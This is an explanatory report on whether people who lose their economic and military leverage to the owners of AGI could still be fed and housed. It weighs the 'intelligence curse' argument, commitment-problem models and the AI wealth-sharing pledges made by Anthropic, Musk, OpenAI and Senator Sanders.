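# The material welfare of people who have no leverage over those in power

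## What leverage is and why people may lose it

Most people live on wages and on services that governments fund largely by taxing them. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with robotics that can do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply than people, would cut off the wages and leave the services to the discretion of whoever owns or commands the machines. If machines also did the fighting, their owners and commanders would have little to fear from everyone else. The question is whether people without leverage could still eat well, live in decent homes and see a doctor, and how long that would last if it depended on goodwill they could not enforce.

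### The terms

Leverage is the ability to make a power holder worse off, either by withholding something it needs (work, taxes, soldiers, votes), as in a strike, or by harming it, as in a revolt. A power holder is whoever controls the resources and the force on which a population's living standard depends. That could be company owners, a state or, conceivably, AI systems. Provision is the income, goods and services that the power holder supplies.

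A benevolent power holder gives some weight to the population's welfare for its own sake, though the weight may be tiny. An indifferent one gives it no weight but wishes nobody harm. It can still deprive people of the land, energy and raw materials they need, because it will put these to another use whenever it gains more by doing so. Goodwill is the willingness to provide for people without needing anything from them or fearing them.

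Material welfare is narrower than freedom or political voice. A person can be healthy and comfortable and have no say in anything. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), a paper on how humanity could lose its influence without any AI seizing power, compares people in such a future to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence". Many readers would call that a catastrophe however well the people were fed, and they may be right. This report is about a separate question, which is whether people would continue to be fed and housed.

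Lacking leverage also differs from lacking property. Landless labourers own nothing, but for a fortnight at harvest time they have plenty of leverage because they can withhold their work. A retired investor may own a great deal and still have very little leverage. The dividends arrive because companies, banks and courts follow the law, and if the payments stopped, the investor would have no work to withhold.

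### How AI could end the incentive to provide

*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, gives the bluntest version of the argument. It draws on the example of oil states, whose rulers can rely on oil revenue instead of taxpayers. The argument has three premises.

The first is about motive. On this view, states and companies look after people because people bring in money, through taxes or profits, and affect whether those in power stay there, through votes or credible threats. Schools, roads and fair courts raise the output that a state can tax. Silicon Valley firms similarly offered free meals and laundry because programmers were scarce and could go elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states' need for taxpayers, an educated workforce and a motivated army gave them reason to fund schools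 and extend political rights.

Drago and Laine take an older example from the paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze weapons were effective but bronze was scarce, so a small chariot-riding elite could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm a large part of the population, and once massed infantry decided battles, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell.

The second premise is that AI removes the need for people's work and taxes. Companies would stop hiring people because machines would do the job more cheaply. Governments would collect their revenue from AI companies and from firms that use AI. Security forces would replace some soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, with machines that follow orders as long as they work as intended. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a state detect and stop unrest before it puts pressure on the government.

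This has not happened yet. AI does a growing share of paid work, but people still vote, and unemployment across the OECD's mostly rich member countries was 5.0% in September, 0.2 points above the record low (OECD, 2026). The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, which draws on surveys in 14 countries, found no widespread displacement of workers. US unemployment fell to 4.0% in November, but Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, explained that it fell because people were leaving the labour force, which had shrunk by 1 million in a year.

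The third premise is that those in power stop investing in people who bring them no return. Drago and Laine argue that this applies even to jobs where customers want a human, such as teaching. Parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the school. Competition makes this worse, because a state that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone an income may fall behind a state that does not. Even a government that wanted to be generous might therefore feel unable to afford it. People would then depend on charity at best, and at worst would earn too little to stay alive.

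The second premise is mostly a definition, because if AGI in the sense above arrives and machines also do the fighting, workers and soldiers are no longer needed. The argument depends much more on the first premise than Drago and Laine acknowledge. They say flatly that powerful actors do not care about people out of goodness of heart, but their examples show only that self-interest is one motive for provision. Elsewhere they are more careful, and grant that an incentive does not settle what a society will do, because cultures and institutions have great inertia. So the argument establishes that ordinary people would lose one support for their living standards, probably the largest. Whether the remaining supports would hold is an empirical question.

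Kulveit and colleagues focus more on systems than on motives. In their account, people keep economies and states working for human ends in two ways. They do so explicitly when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do so implicitly, because the system cannot run without human labour and thought and so has to sustain the people who supply them. Labour receives about 60% of US national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it, so today's economy is mostly people producing things for people. The implicit mechanism is easy to overlook, they say, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

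The paper also distinguishes relative disempowerment from the harsher absolute kind. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps through dividends or a universal income, but their share of influence falls towards zero. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even as the economy booms, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy or because supply chains for human goods decline. Only the second is a failure of material welfare, but the paper describes one way the first could lead to it. If the state supports everyone out of AI profits, citizens depend on it for income but no longer fund it. Redistribution therefore solves the income problem in a way that gives the government leverage over the people it supports.

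Some people take the argument seriously without being persuaded that it is urgent. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the likelihood of these scenarios very uncertain. One objection it lists is that advanced AI might help people deal with them.

### Capital after wages

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could help a small group to seize power, replied to the paper in a set of rough notes, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Davidson accepts that wages vanish, but points out that if machines do the work and earn no wages, everything the economy produces goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI could manage their investments for them. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between cheaply made copies would push those wages down to the cost of the computing power the systems run on, and governments could tax whatever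 was left.

This reply is fairly convincing against the claim that *all* humans lose out. It is much less comforting for people without leverage, because someone who has lived on wages and owns a used car gets nothing from somebody else's ownership of the data centres. Davidson acknowledges in the notes that "a small fraction of" humans would own the capital, and accepts that the incentive argument describes one way power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials.

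Davidson sketches a remedy in which the state would tax AI once to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them draw only the returns. Each person would then have an income that did not depend on the government choosing to redistribute every year.

Kulveit objected in the comments that property rights look solid in Britain or the United States only because a state enforces them, so a population living on capital depends more on the state than one living on wages. Davidson asked why, since property surely depends entirely on the state today as well. A commenter writing on Kulveit's behalf replied, seemingly correctly, that workers who lose their savings to theft can still earn wages, while pensioners who lose their pensions may starve. An endowment of shares is better than an annual handout because taking shares away requires open confiscation, while a handout can end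 if nobody renews it. But the owners of the shares would still have no leverage, and would have to trust whoever runs the courts and the police.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Power holders may promise to provide for people who have no leverage, but such promises face what economists call a commitment problem. A promise is not credible if those who make it will later gain by breaking it and nobody will then be able to stop them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2000) uses this idea to explain why nineteenth-century elites who feared revolution gave poor men the vote instead of just giving them money.

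In a made-up example, an elite has an income of 100 a year, and the poor are about to revolt. A revolt would permanently reduce the elite's income to 60, so the elite promises the poor 30 a year not to revolt. Paying leaves it with 70, which is better than 60, so it pays while the threat lasts. When the threat passes the next year, the elite can keep the full 100 by not paying, so it stops.

The poor can foresee that the elite will pay them only when they are able to revolt. Suppose a revolt would take 40 a year from the elite, of which the poor would get 20 and the rest would be lost in the destruction. The poor would do better with a reliable transfer of 30 a year. But if they can revolt in only one year in ten, the elite's promise of 30 is worth 30 now and an average of about 3 a year afterwards, so patient people would do better to revolt while they can. The elite therefore gives them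 the vote. Poor voters will set the transfer at 30 every year, which leaves the elite with 70 a year, more than the 60 it would keep after a revolt.

A promise can hold without democracy if the threat behind it never goes away for long. If the poor in the same example could instead threaten revolt nine years in ten, the promise would be worth about 27 a year, they would accept it, and the elite could keep its monopoly of power. Acemoglu and Robinson show more generally that the elite has to share power when the threat is less frequent than some critical level, and that money is enough when it is more frequent. They suggest that this is why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, got a welfare state in the nineteenth century without an extension of the vote.

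With AGI, the frequency could drop to zero and stay there. The elite in the example would then have no reason to pay or to share power.

Many countries have already extended the vote, so the commitment may be in place, but the model assumes that nobody can take voting rights back. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024), written for the Nobel prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared with Simon Johnson, gives reasons to think this assumption is realistic. Parties and trade unions have invested in democracy and will fight to keep it, and the mass of people has better control over the army than before. These are both forms of leverage, and both weaken if unions have no labour to withdraw and the army has few soldiers. Habit and law may still preserve the vote, but that is a different kind of protection from the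 one in the model.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences also works through a simpler, one-period model that brings out something less obvious. People can put their assets, including their skills, into the formal economy, where a unit earns *A*, or into an informal one, where it earns a smaller amount *B* and the elite can seize only a fraction *θ* of it. A revolution destroys part of the economy and leaves a fraction *μ*. People revolt if

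*μ* > (1 − *θ*)*B*/*A*,

that is, if their share of what survives beats what they can hide. When *μ* is too low for that, the elite stays in power and takes whatever it can reach, so people retreat to the informal economy and total output falls by *λh*(*A* − *B*), where *λ* is their share of the population and *h* the assets each of them holds. A binding agreement would recover that output and leave both sides better off. Even an elite with nothing to fear therefore has something to gain from treating people decently, namely their work. If their work is worth nothing to the elite, that gain goes to zero as well, and the elite would not want a binding agreement even if somebody could draw one up.

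The people in these models care only about their own consumption, so the elite is an indifferent power holder by assumption. A benevolent elite could keep paying after the threat had gone, if it valued the result at 30 or more. Acemoglu and Robinson consider the similar view that elites widened the vote because their values had changed. They accept that this probably played some part, especially in votes for women, but judge that fear of revolution was the main reason poorer men got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. In Britain, taxes rose after the reforms of 1867 and 1884 widened the vote, from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% by 1927. That record fits their account well, but we can't infer from it what the same elites would have done with no revolution to fear.

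### Three outcomes and four questions

If people lose their leverage, their material position could change in roughly three ways. First, the owners of AI could pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, and some AI companies have made promises along those lines. Recipients would decide what to buy. Second, people could become wards, whose property and affairs are legally managed by a guardian. They might live very comfortably, but the guardian would choose their housing and doctor. Third, those in power could neglect them, leaving them with whatever they could grow, make and trade among themselves, using land and energy that nobody else wanted.

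These can turn into one another. A UBI becomes more like wardship if its payer adds conditions every few years, and wardship becomes neglect if the guardian loses interest.

Many populations have depended on someone who needed little from them. Four questions help compare their histories: what the power holder provided, why it did so, who could enforce the provision, and what happened when costs rose or the power holder's intentions changed. The reason matters because a payment that looks like kindness may be meant to keep people quiet, as the German example suggests. Enforcement often depends on a third-party enforcer, such as a court, electorate, donor or advocate, that has leverage of its own and uses it on behalf of people who have none. The last question matters because almost any arrangement looks generous in a good year.

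None of these populations had exactly zero leverage. Kulveit and colleagues observe that even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its police, and past systems that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed because they depended on people. Each case therefore needs an account of what its people could still withhold or threaten, and of who might have acted for them. If provision lasted, this remaining leverage may be part of the reason. A case where provision failed despite it is stronger evidence that people with no leverage would fare badly, although past power holders were also far poorer than the owners of an automated economy would be, and had more to lose by being generous.

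## What AI companies and their owners have promised to share

Several people who own or run AI companies have said that everyone should get something from the wealth AI creates. Their promises range from shares a company has already set aside to forecasts of abundance that oblige nobody to pay for it. The exact terms matter because these people are among those who might one day hold power.

### Anthropic's fund

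Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has gone furthest. On 18 October 2026, it committed 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Anthropic did not name the recipients, but said the fund might explore large donations to conventional nonprofits or "direct distributions to specific populations". It also said that some problems, such as AI's disruption of workers' jobs, may need more than the $200 million it had already committed.

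It is unclear whether the stockholders ever voted. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) compares the announcement with the registration statement that Anthropic filed eight days later for its stock-market listing. In the filing, Anthropic states that it has already contributed 846,840,960 shares, but it does not mention a vote. Those shares were 5% of the total at the end of June, counting shares that staff options and similar claims could still create.

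Anthropic still controls the shares, though, because the fund is a limited liability company that it wholly owns. Until it approves a governance structure for the fund, the board decides what the fund gives away and to whom, and the shares may be donated, transferred or sold. They carry no vote on general matters. In October Anthropic promised to publish the fund's structure and governance within months.

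The rule for adding shares is stricter than the announcement suggested. Token Runner reports from the filing that the share price must have closed above the threshold on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and that its ten-day average must also be above the threshold. The baseline is the price at the initial public offering (IPO), which closed on 20 November at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026), so the first threshold is $124.50. If the price meets both conditions, the board may add up to 2% but doesn't have to add any.

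Still, the rule could matter a great deal if people lose their wages. A hundredfold rise in the share price would pass eleven thresholds, and if the board added the full 2% each time, the fund would grow to roughly a quarter of the company. The fund could then pay every American about $4,000 a year at today's population, if the board chose to spend it that way.

Nobody outside the company could make the board do so. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who controls the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. A company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, which fills the remaining seats. The trust has chosen four of the seven directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) adds that the existing trustees appoint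 new trustees. The people the fund might support have no part in choosing directors or trustees.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. But under Delaware law, where it is incorporated, only stockholders with a sizeable holding, and not the intended beneficiaries, can sue over how directors strike that balance. If a fund paid displaced workers a monthly sum for five years and then stopped, the workers would have no claim unless the fund had signed a contract with them.

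Anthropic set up a limited liability company rather than a charity. It says it did so to be able to switch between different forms of giving. This reason has some merit, because an American charity can relieve hardship but generally cannot send cheques to people regardless of need. But the choice also gives up the most obvious third-party enforcer, a state attorney general, who could have gone to court if a charity's directors misused its assets.

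The co-founders made a much larger promise of their own when they founded Anthropic, pledging to donate 80% of their equity in it. The Associated Press describes the pledge as 80% of their wealth, which would be broader (*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, ABC News, 2026). About half of the employees have also pledged shares, and the company matches those gifts. Anthropic calculates that the pledges, the matching and the new fund together dedicate roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The donors choose the causes, so they could fulfill their pledges by giving to a cancer charity or a research institute instead of to households.

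### Musk's shares and OpenAI's proposal

Elon Musk owns a large part of SpaceX, the rocket company that took over his AI business, xAI, in early 2026. For several years he has predicted a "universal high income", meaning that machines will make everyone rich rather than just keep them out of poverty. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, Trammell and Ho (2026) suggest the phrase could describe a basic income set at a fixed percentage of national output, which would become a high income if output grew enormously. Musk has not specified an amount or a date, or promised to fund it.

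Musk's other promise is far more definite. On 19 October, the day after Anthropic announced its fund, Musk said that every "kid" in America would receive one of Musk's own SpaceX shares the following year (Berkowitz, *Musk pledges 1 SpaceX share for every child in America*, 2026). The gift would be worth nearly $11 billion. Each share was worth about $150 at the time, and Musk wrote that it would be "the first of many" (ABC News, *Elon Musk vows to give a share of SpaceX stock*, 2026).

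Musk announced the plan in a social media post, which does not bind him, so he can still change the terms or drop it. Once the children have their shares, they will no longer need his goodwill to keep them, but $150 would not support them for long.

In April 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, proposed a public wealth fund that would hold investments on the public's behalf and give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. OpenAI left it to policymakers and AI companies to work out how to fill the fund, so there is no amount to report. The fund is one of a set of policy ideas in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), which calls them "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to challenge them or choose among them through the democratic process. OpenAI's definite offer was research grants of up to $100,000, and up to $1 million in credits for using its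 models, for people who would work on such policies.

A legislature would have to create the fund, decide who pays into it and set the payments to citizens. The payments would then be a promise by the state, which could change them.

### A compulsory half, and what the sums come to

In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed to do by law what the companies have offered to do voluntarily, and on a very different scale. His bill would give the public a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies, managed by an independent commission (McNeal, 2026, *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*). The stake is worth an estimated $7 trillion, and a first annual dividend of 5% would pay everyone in the country about $1,000. The plan also includes money for housing and other public needs, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*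 (2026).

Sanders's bill would give the public both money from large AI companies and power over them. 杨 reports in *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税*, citing Bloomberg, that the bill would impose a one-off 50% tax, payable in shares, on AI companies with yearly revenue of at least $200 million. The government would hold voting shares, have equal representation on each board and be able to block decisions that harm the public. Sanders believes the idea has support in both parties, but says members of Congress who discuss regulating AI face a flood of hostile ads paid for by the industry.

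The table compares the plans on one scale. It assumes 342 million Americans and a yearly return of 4%, a common rule of thumb for what an investor can withdraw each year without using up the capital.

| Plan | Total value | Per person, once | Per person, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund, at $88.91 a share | $75 billion | $220 | $9 |
| Everything Anthropic counts as dedicated to the public good (20% of shares) | $300 billion | $880 | $35 |
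| Musk's SpaceX shares, children only | $11 billion | $150 | $6 |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $20,500 | $820 |

The first row uses the closing price on 20 November that Zinner reports. The second uses the valuation at the IPO price, roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). These values change quickly. The shares had closed at just over $97 on 19 November (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), so the fund lost nearly $7 billion in value in one day.

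None of these sums would support someone who had lost their wages. The US poverty line for a person living alone is about $16,000 a year. Even Sanders's plan would pay only about $1,000, the amount Alaska gave each eligible resident from its oil fund in 2025. Americans are about 4% of the world's population. If Anthropic's fund were divided among everyone in the world whose work AI might replace, each person would get a single payment of about $9.

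The fund in Sanders's bill is about ninety times as large as Anthropic's. It takes ten times as large a share, and it takes it from companies worth about $14 trillion together, some nine times as much as Anthropic alone. If all those companies copied Anthropic and set aside 5%, the total would be $700 billion, or about $80 a year for each American. Voluntary giving at the most generous rate that any of these companies has so far chosen would therefore leave a very large gap, unless the companies grew enormously. (The $7 trillion may itself be optimistic, since investors who had just lost half of their holding would probably pay less for the other half.)

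### Who controls the capital

These plans differ in size and in how much control recipients have over the capital that generates their income. Trammell and Ho rank the main redistribution schemes by that control.

They place philanthropy lowest because its recipients control nothing. Under a universal basic income, citizens have indirect influence because they elect the lawmakers who can tax and regulate companies that do business in the country. A sovereign wealth fund, in which the state owns shares and distributes the returns, also gives the state votes as a shareholder. The fund keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, even though the state may no longer be able to tax it. Under universal basic capital, people own the shares personally, so they can vote and collect dividends without going through the state.

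Trammell and Ho then take the principle to its extreme and consider letting people own actual machines, each fitted with a device that lets its owner redirect it, shut it down or even destroy it. They concede that this might sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be very dangerous. But owners could switch off some capital, much as striking workers withhold labour, so this is the only scheme on the list that would give people back the leverage they lost.

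Anthropic's fund consists of shares, but it is closer to philanthropy because the recipients would get neither the shares nor any votes. Sanders's bill would create a sovereign wealth fund with unusually strong powers over the companies. Musk's gift is a very small form of universal basic capital for children. Davidson proposed a much larger endowment of the same kind. Both are open to Kulveit's objection that ownership depends on the state.

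Trammell and Ho point out that a democratic fund voting a large block of shares might steer a company better than millions of small holders could. They also ask why the state should hand out capital rather than cash, which people could use to buy shares if they wanted. One answer is that many people would save too little because they grew up in a world where they could support themselves by working. Another is that concentrated ownership endangers everyone, including people who did save, if the richest can use their robots to gain political power. The state may also be able to invest more cheaply than individuals can.

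Trammell and Ho describe a "philanthropic equilibrium" in which robot owners all benefit from cooperating with one another, and one condition of that cooperation happens to be that each owner gives something to the rest of the population every year. Even an owner who doesn't care about the recipients has a reason to give, because the other owners would stop cooperating with anyone who stopped giving.

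A promise to share could hold if owners enforce it on each other, though it might not. In a made-up example, ten owners each gain 5 a year by trading with the other nine. Each pays 1 a year to the public, and the others refuse to trade with anyone who does not pay. An owner who alone stops paying saves 1 a year but loses 5, so all ten pay, and could in principle keep paying forever.

But if the ten owners all agreed to stop paying, each would save 1 and still gain 5. Their agreement punishes an owner who stops alone, but not all ten stopping together, and the public has no say in the decision. Trammell and Ho worry about this kind of renegotiation. They also mention shocks to the history of play. If one owner misses a payment in a bad year and the others let it pass, they may all stop expecting punishment, and the payments may never resume. As far as Trammell and Ho know, nobody proposes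 relying on such an arrangement.

They think it may be too fatalistic to say that transfers are doomed unless people control capital. Nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose work the economy does not value highly, above all the elderly. And if one rich person evades taxes, the others in effect organise against the evader, because their taxes pay for the courts that force everyone to contribute. These arrangements need not end when labour loses its value. The difference from the dinner party is that ending them today requires a change in the law, and the recipients of transfers can vote.

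### What happened to OpenAI's profit cap

OpenAI once made a promise far larger than any in the table. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 created a company that could raise money from investors. First-round investors could get back at most a hundred times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later rounds. Everything above the caps would belong to the nonprofit.

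Few investments return a hundredfold, so the cap would have made little difference to a moderately successful company. It was meant for the extreme case in which AI came to earn a large part of the world's income. Nearly all of OpenAI's profits would then go to an organisation that had promised to benefit humanity.

The cap on returns lasted six years. Training AI models became much more expensive, and OpenAI needed investors who wanted ordinary shares. In March 2025 SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, but could cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that capped returns had made sense when a single company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not when there were many strong competitors.

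OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim on returns above the caps and received about 26% of an ordinary company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Split equally, that would have been $380 for each American, or $15 a year. The foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years. It initially committed $25 billion to health research and to protecting society against risks from AI, but did not promise households an income.

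Whether the public lost by this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that the caps had entitled investors to $1 trillion in all. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, investors would have taken everything under the old rule, while the foundation now gets $260 billion. If it paid out $100 trillion, the nonprofit would have received $99 trillion under the old rule, while its 26% stake now gives it $26 trillion, plus whatever the warrant adds. The foundation is therefore better off under the new terms if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse off if OpenAI makes the extreme profits the cap was designed for, which is also when people would need the money most.

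OpenAI could not make the change entirely on its own terms. The attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and can sue if directors divert assets from the charitable purpose. OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. The company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with both attorneys general and objections from civic groups.

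The two attorneys general then attached conditions to the final deal. The foundation keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, and the foundation's safety committee can stop a model's release. OpenAI must also give notice of important changes in governance, and the attorneys general can go to court if it breaks its commitments.

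The attorneys general of Delaware and California preserved the nonprofit's control, which was at risk, but not the cap. Their conditions do not entitle any member of the public to a payment, because supervision of a charity protects its charitable purpose and leaves the directors to decide how to pursue it. Both attorneys general are elected, so the protection they offered depended on voters and on courts that companies obey. Anthropic's fund is a subsidiary, not a charity, so it would not come under even this supervision unless the company changed its form.

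### Do billionaires keep their pledges?

The promises by Musk and Anthropic's co-founders are personal, and promises like these have a longer record. In 2010 Warren Buffett, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates started the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give most of their wealth to charity during their lifetimes or in their wills. Its organisers describe it as a moral commitment and not a legal contract. Musk signed in 2012.

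The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, examined the signatories' record in a 2025 report, *The Giving Pledge at 15*. The original American signatories were 57 people and couples, 32 of whom were still billionaires. The wealth of those 32 had grown by 283% since 2010, or by 166% after inflation. Laura and John Arnold were the only living original couple who had given away enough to meet the pledge. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met it.

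The institute estimated that the original signatories had donated about $206 billion, about 80% of it to private foundations, which the donors or their families often control. The public does not benefit from this money until the foundations spend it, and American law requires most foundations to spend only about 5% of their assets a year.

The Giving Pledge organisation called the findings misleading and said they relied on incomplete data. The objection is partly fair. The pledge lets people wait until they die to give, so a living billionaire who has given away a tenth of their fortune has not broken it. Few people have ever given as much as some signatories. Buffett has donated more than $60 billion, and Gates announced in 2025 that the Gates Foundation would spend virtually all of his remaining fortune and close in 2045. The record of signatories who have died is harder to explain away,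 though even for them the institute could count only the gifts it could trace.

Part of the shortfall arises without any bad faith, because the fortunes grow faster than their owners give them away. Growth of 283% over fifteen years is about 9.4% a year. A donor who gives away 5% of such a fortune each year still gets richer, and would have to give away more than 9.4% a year to shrink it. If AI makes capital grow even faster, donors could give away enormous sums and still fall further behind a pledge to give away most of their wealth.

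That is less of a problem for recipients than for the pledge, because recipients need enough to live on and don't need the giver to become poor. The timing should worry them more, because a pledge that the donor can honour at any point before death is of little use to somebody who has rent due now.

### Why they promised

The companies and their owners made these offers while the public could still tax, sue and regulate them. Anthropic announced its fund as it prepared for a record IPO "in the face of increasingly negative public reactions" to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). A day later, *Musk pledges SpaceX share giveaway to every US child* (Rao, 2026) also linked the SpaceX gift to tech firms' efforts to win over a sceptical public. Four months before these pledges, Sanders had published the text of a bill to take half of the companies.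 Even an owner who cared nothing for the public might well have offered 5% in those circumstances to reduce the risk of losing 50%.

The offers may still be sincere, since people often do something both because they think it right and because it is useful to them. But we can't tell from the offers how much their makers would still share if sharing stopped being useful to them. Most of the offers also haven't yet required their makers to give up anything they urgently needed. Sarah Kreps, a technology policy scholar at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's public purpose will come when it is costly. Zinner reports that Anthropic had about $70.7 billion of contractual commitments falling due in the year after September 2026, nearly as much as the whole fund is worth. The company has just raised about $117 billion, so for now it can afford both the commitments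 and the fund.

The pledge by Anthropic's co-founders is better evidence of goodwill, because they made it when the company was new, long before it had a hostile public to placate or a stock-market listing to protect. But the promise cost them little then, since their shares were worth little and might have ended up worth nothing. The shares are now worth many billions, and how much the founders give away in the next few years will be better evidence than the promise, although they will get American tax deductions for every gift.

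## The argument that a small share of AI wealth would be enough

Nobody could live on the sums that AI companies and their owners have pledged so far. A common reply is that this will hardly matter, because AI would make the world so rich that a tiny share of total income could keep everyone comfortable. The argument depends on two premises, that the cost of a comfortable life stays fixed as the world grows richer and that at least some of the owners are slightly generous.

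If this is right, people could lose all their leverage and suffer little material harm, because a power holder who cared about them even slightly could look after them at almost no cost.

### What share it would take

The share of total income needed is

*s* = *N* × *c* / *W*,

where *N* is the number of people to support, *c* is the yearly cost of supporting each of them and *W* is total yearly income. Supporting all 8.2 billion people at $20,000 a year would cost $164 trillion. World output is about $120 trillion at market exchange rates.

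| World output | Share needed |
|---|---|
| Today's | 137% |
| 10 times today's | 13.7% |
| 100 times today's | 1.4% |

Dividing everything the world now produces equally would give each person only about $14,600. Even after adjusting for lower prices in poor countries, giving everyone $20,000 would take around four-fifths of world output, which is still unworkable. The United States alone could afford it now, because paying $20,000 to each of 342 million Americans would cost $6.8 trillion, a little over a fifth of national income. The argument depends on enormous growth mainly because it includes people in poorer countries.

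The shares in the table also depend on every owner contributing. If the owners of only a tenth of the world's income contribute, they have to give ten times the share shown, which is about 14% of their income at 100 times today's output.

### Sixteen doublings and a moon for everyone

Rudolf Laine, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, worked out a version with far fewer givers. In it, American billionaires spend 1% of their wealth on people in other countries. For that 1% to give every person on Earth $500,000, or $4.1 quadrillion in all, their fortunes would have to total $410 quadrillion. Starting from about $6 trillion, their wealth would have to grow nearly 70,000-fold, which takes 16 doublings. At the 4% yearly return used for the pledges, $500,000 yields $20,000 a year, so Laine's target is the same comfortable life as in the table above.

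How long this takes depends almost entirely on the growth rate.

| Growth rate | Years to grow 100 times | Years for 16 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 156 | 375 |
| 10% a year | 48 | 116 |
| 30% a year | 18 | 42 |
| Doubling every year | 7 | 16 |
| Doubling every three months | 1.7 | 4 |

Laine had in mind something like the last row, an economy that doubles in months. At 3% growth, roughly the pace of the world economy in recent decades, the money would arrive in about the year 2400. Laine worried less about a shortage of material comfort than about a society in which nobody could rise by their own efforts. But Laine allowed that comfort could also be at risk if growth were slower or if much of the world's population lost its power along the way.

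Scott Alexander replied to Laine in January 2025 with *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that a tiny amount of redistribution, plus private charity, might let even the poor live like kings. A year later, in *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he based the argument on a single donor, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has pledged to give 10% of his wealth to the less fortunate. Alexander wrote that the worst case for everyone else is therefore "owning a terraformed moon in one of his galaxies".

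This was partly a joke, but the arithmetic is fine. Alexander puts our galaxy at 400 billion stars. A tenth of a galaxy that size would be 40 billion stars, or nearly five for every person alive.

Many readers disliked the post, and Alexander restated the argument more soberly in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415*. The original addressed well-off people in Silicon Valley who feared falling into a "permanent underclass". If the economy grows 100-fold, as it might in a new industrial revolution, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Somebody with no savings would stay as well off as today if 1% of wealth were redistributed. If people colonise the solar system and the economy grows a million-fold, 0.0001% would be enough. Americans already redistribute about 2% of income through charity and 25% through government, so Alexander expects the world to redistribute enough.

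The 1% figure works within one country. If 1% of a world economy 100 times as large as today's were shared equally among everyone, each person would get today's world average of about $14,600 a year. Most people would be richer, but most Americans would be much poorer.

### Whether a state could fund a basic income from AI

Alexander and Laine assume the growth will happen and ask what it would buy. Nayebi (2025), in *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income*, asks how good AI has to be before a government could pay for a UBI out of AI profits alone. The payment of $12,000 a year for each American adult is below the poverty line for a person living alone, and would cost about 11% of GDP in total.

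In the model, machines do 42% of the tasks in the economy and people do the rest, and no new jobs appear. AI makes the machines *γ* times as productive as automation was before AI. The two kinds of task need each other, so as machine work gets cheaper, spending shifts towards what people do, and this slows the growth of the machine owners' share of income. The UBI becomes affordable once *γ* reaches

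*γ*\* = [*b* / (*Θ*(1 − *k*)*R*)]^*σ*,

where *b* is the cost of the UBI as a share of GDP, *Θ* is the share of the machines' income that the state takes, *k* is the part of that take lost to running costs, and *R* is the machines' share of national income before AI. The exponent *σ*, which Nayebi sets at 0.66, measures how easily one kind of task can replace the other. With *b* at 11%, *Θ* at 14.5% (about what American companies actually pay in federal profit tax), *k* at 60% and *R* at about 14%, the threshold comes out at 5.6. Nayebi accordingly reports that AI needs to be only five or six times as productive as earlier automation, without any new taxes. AI would get there by about 2031 if its productivity doubled every two years, or 2052 if it doubled every ten.

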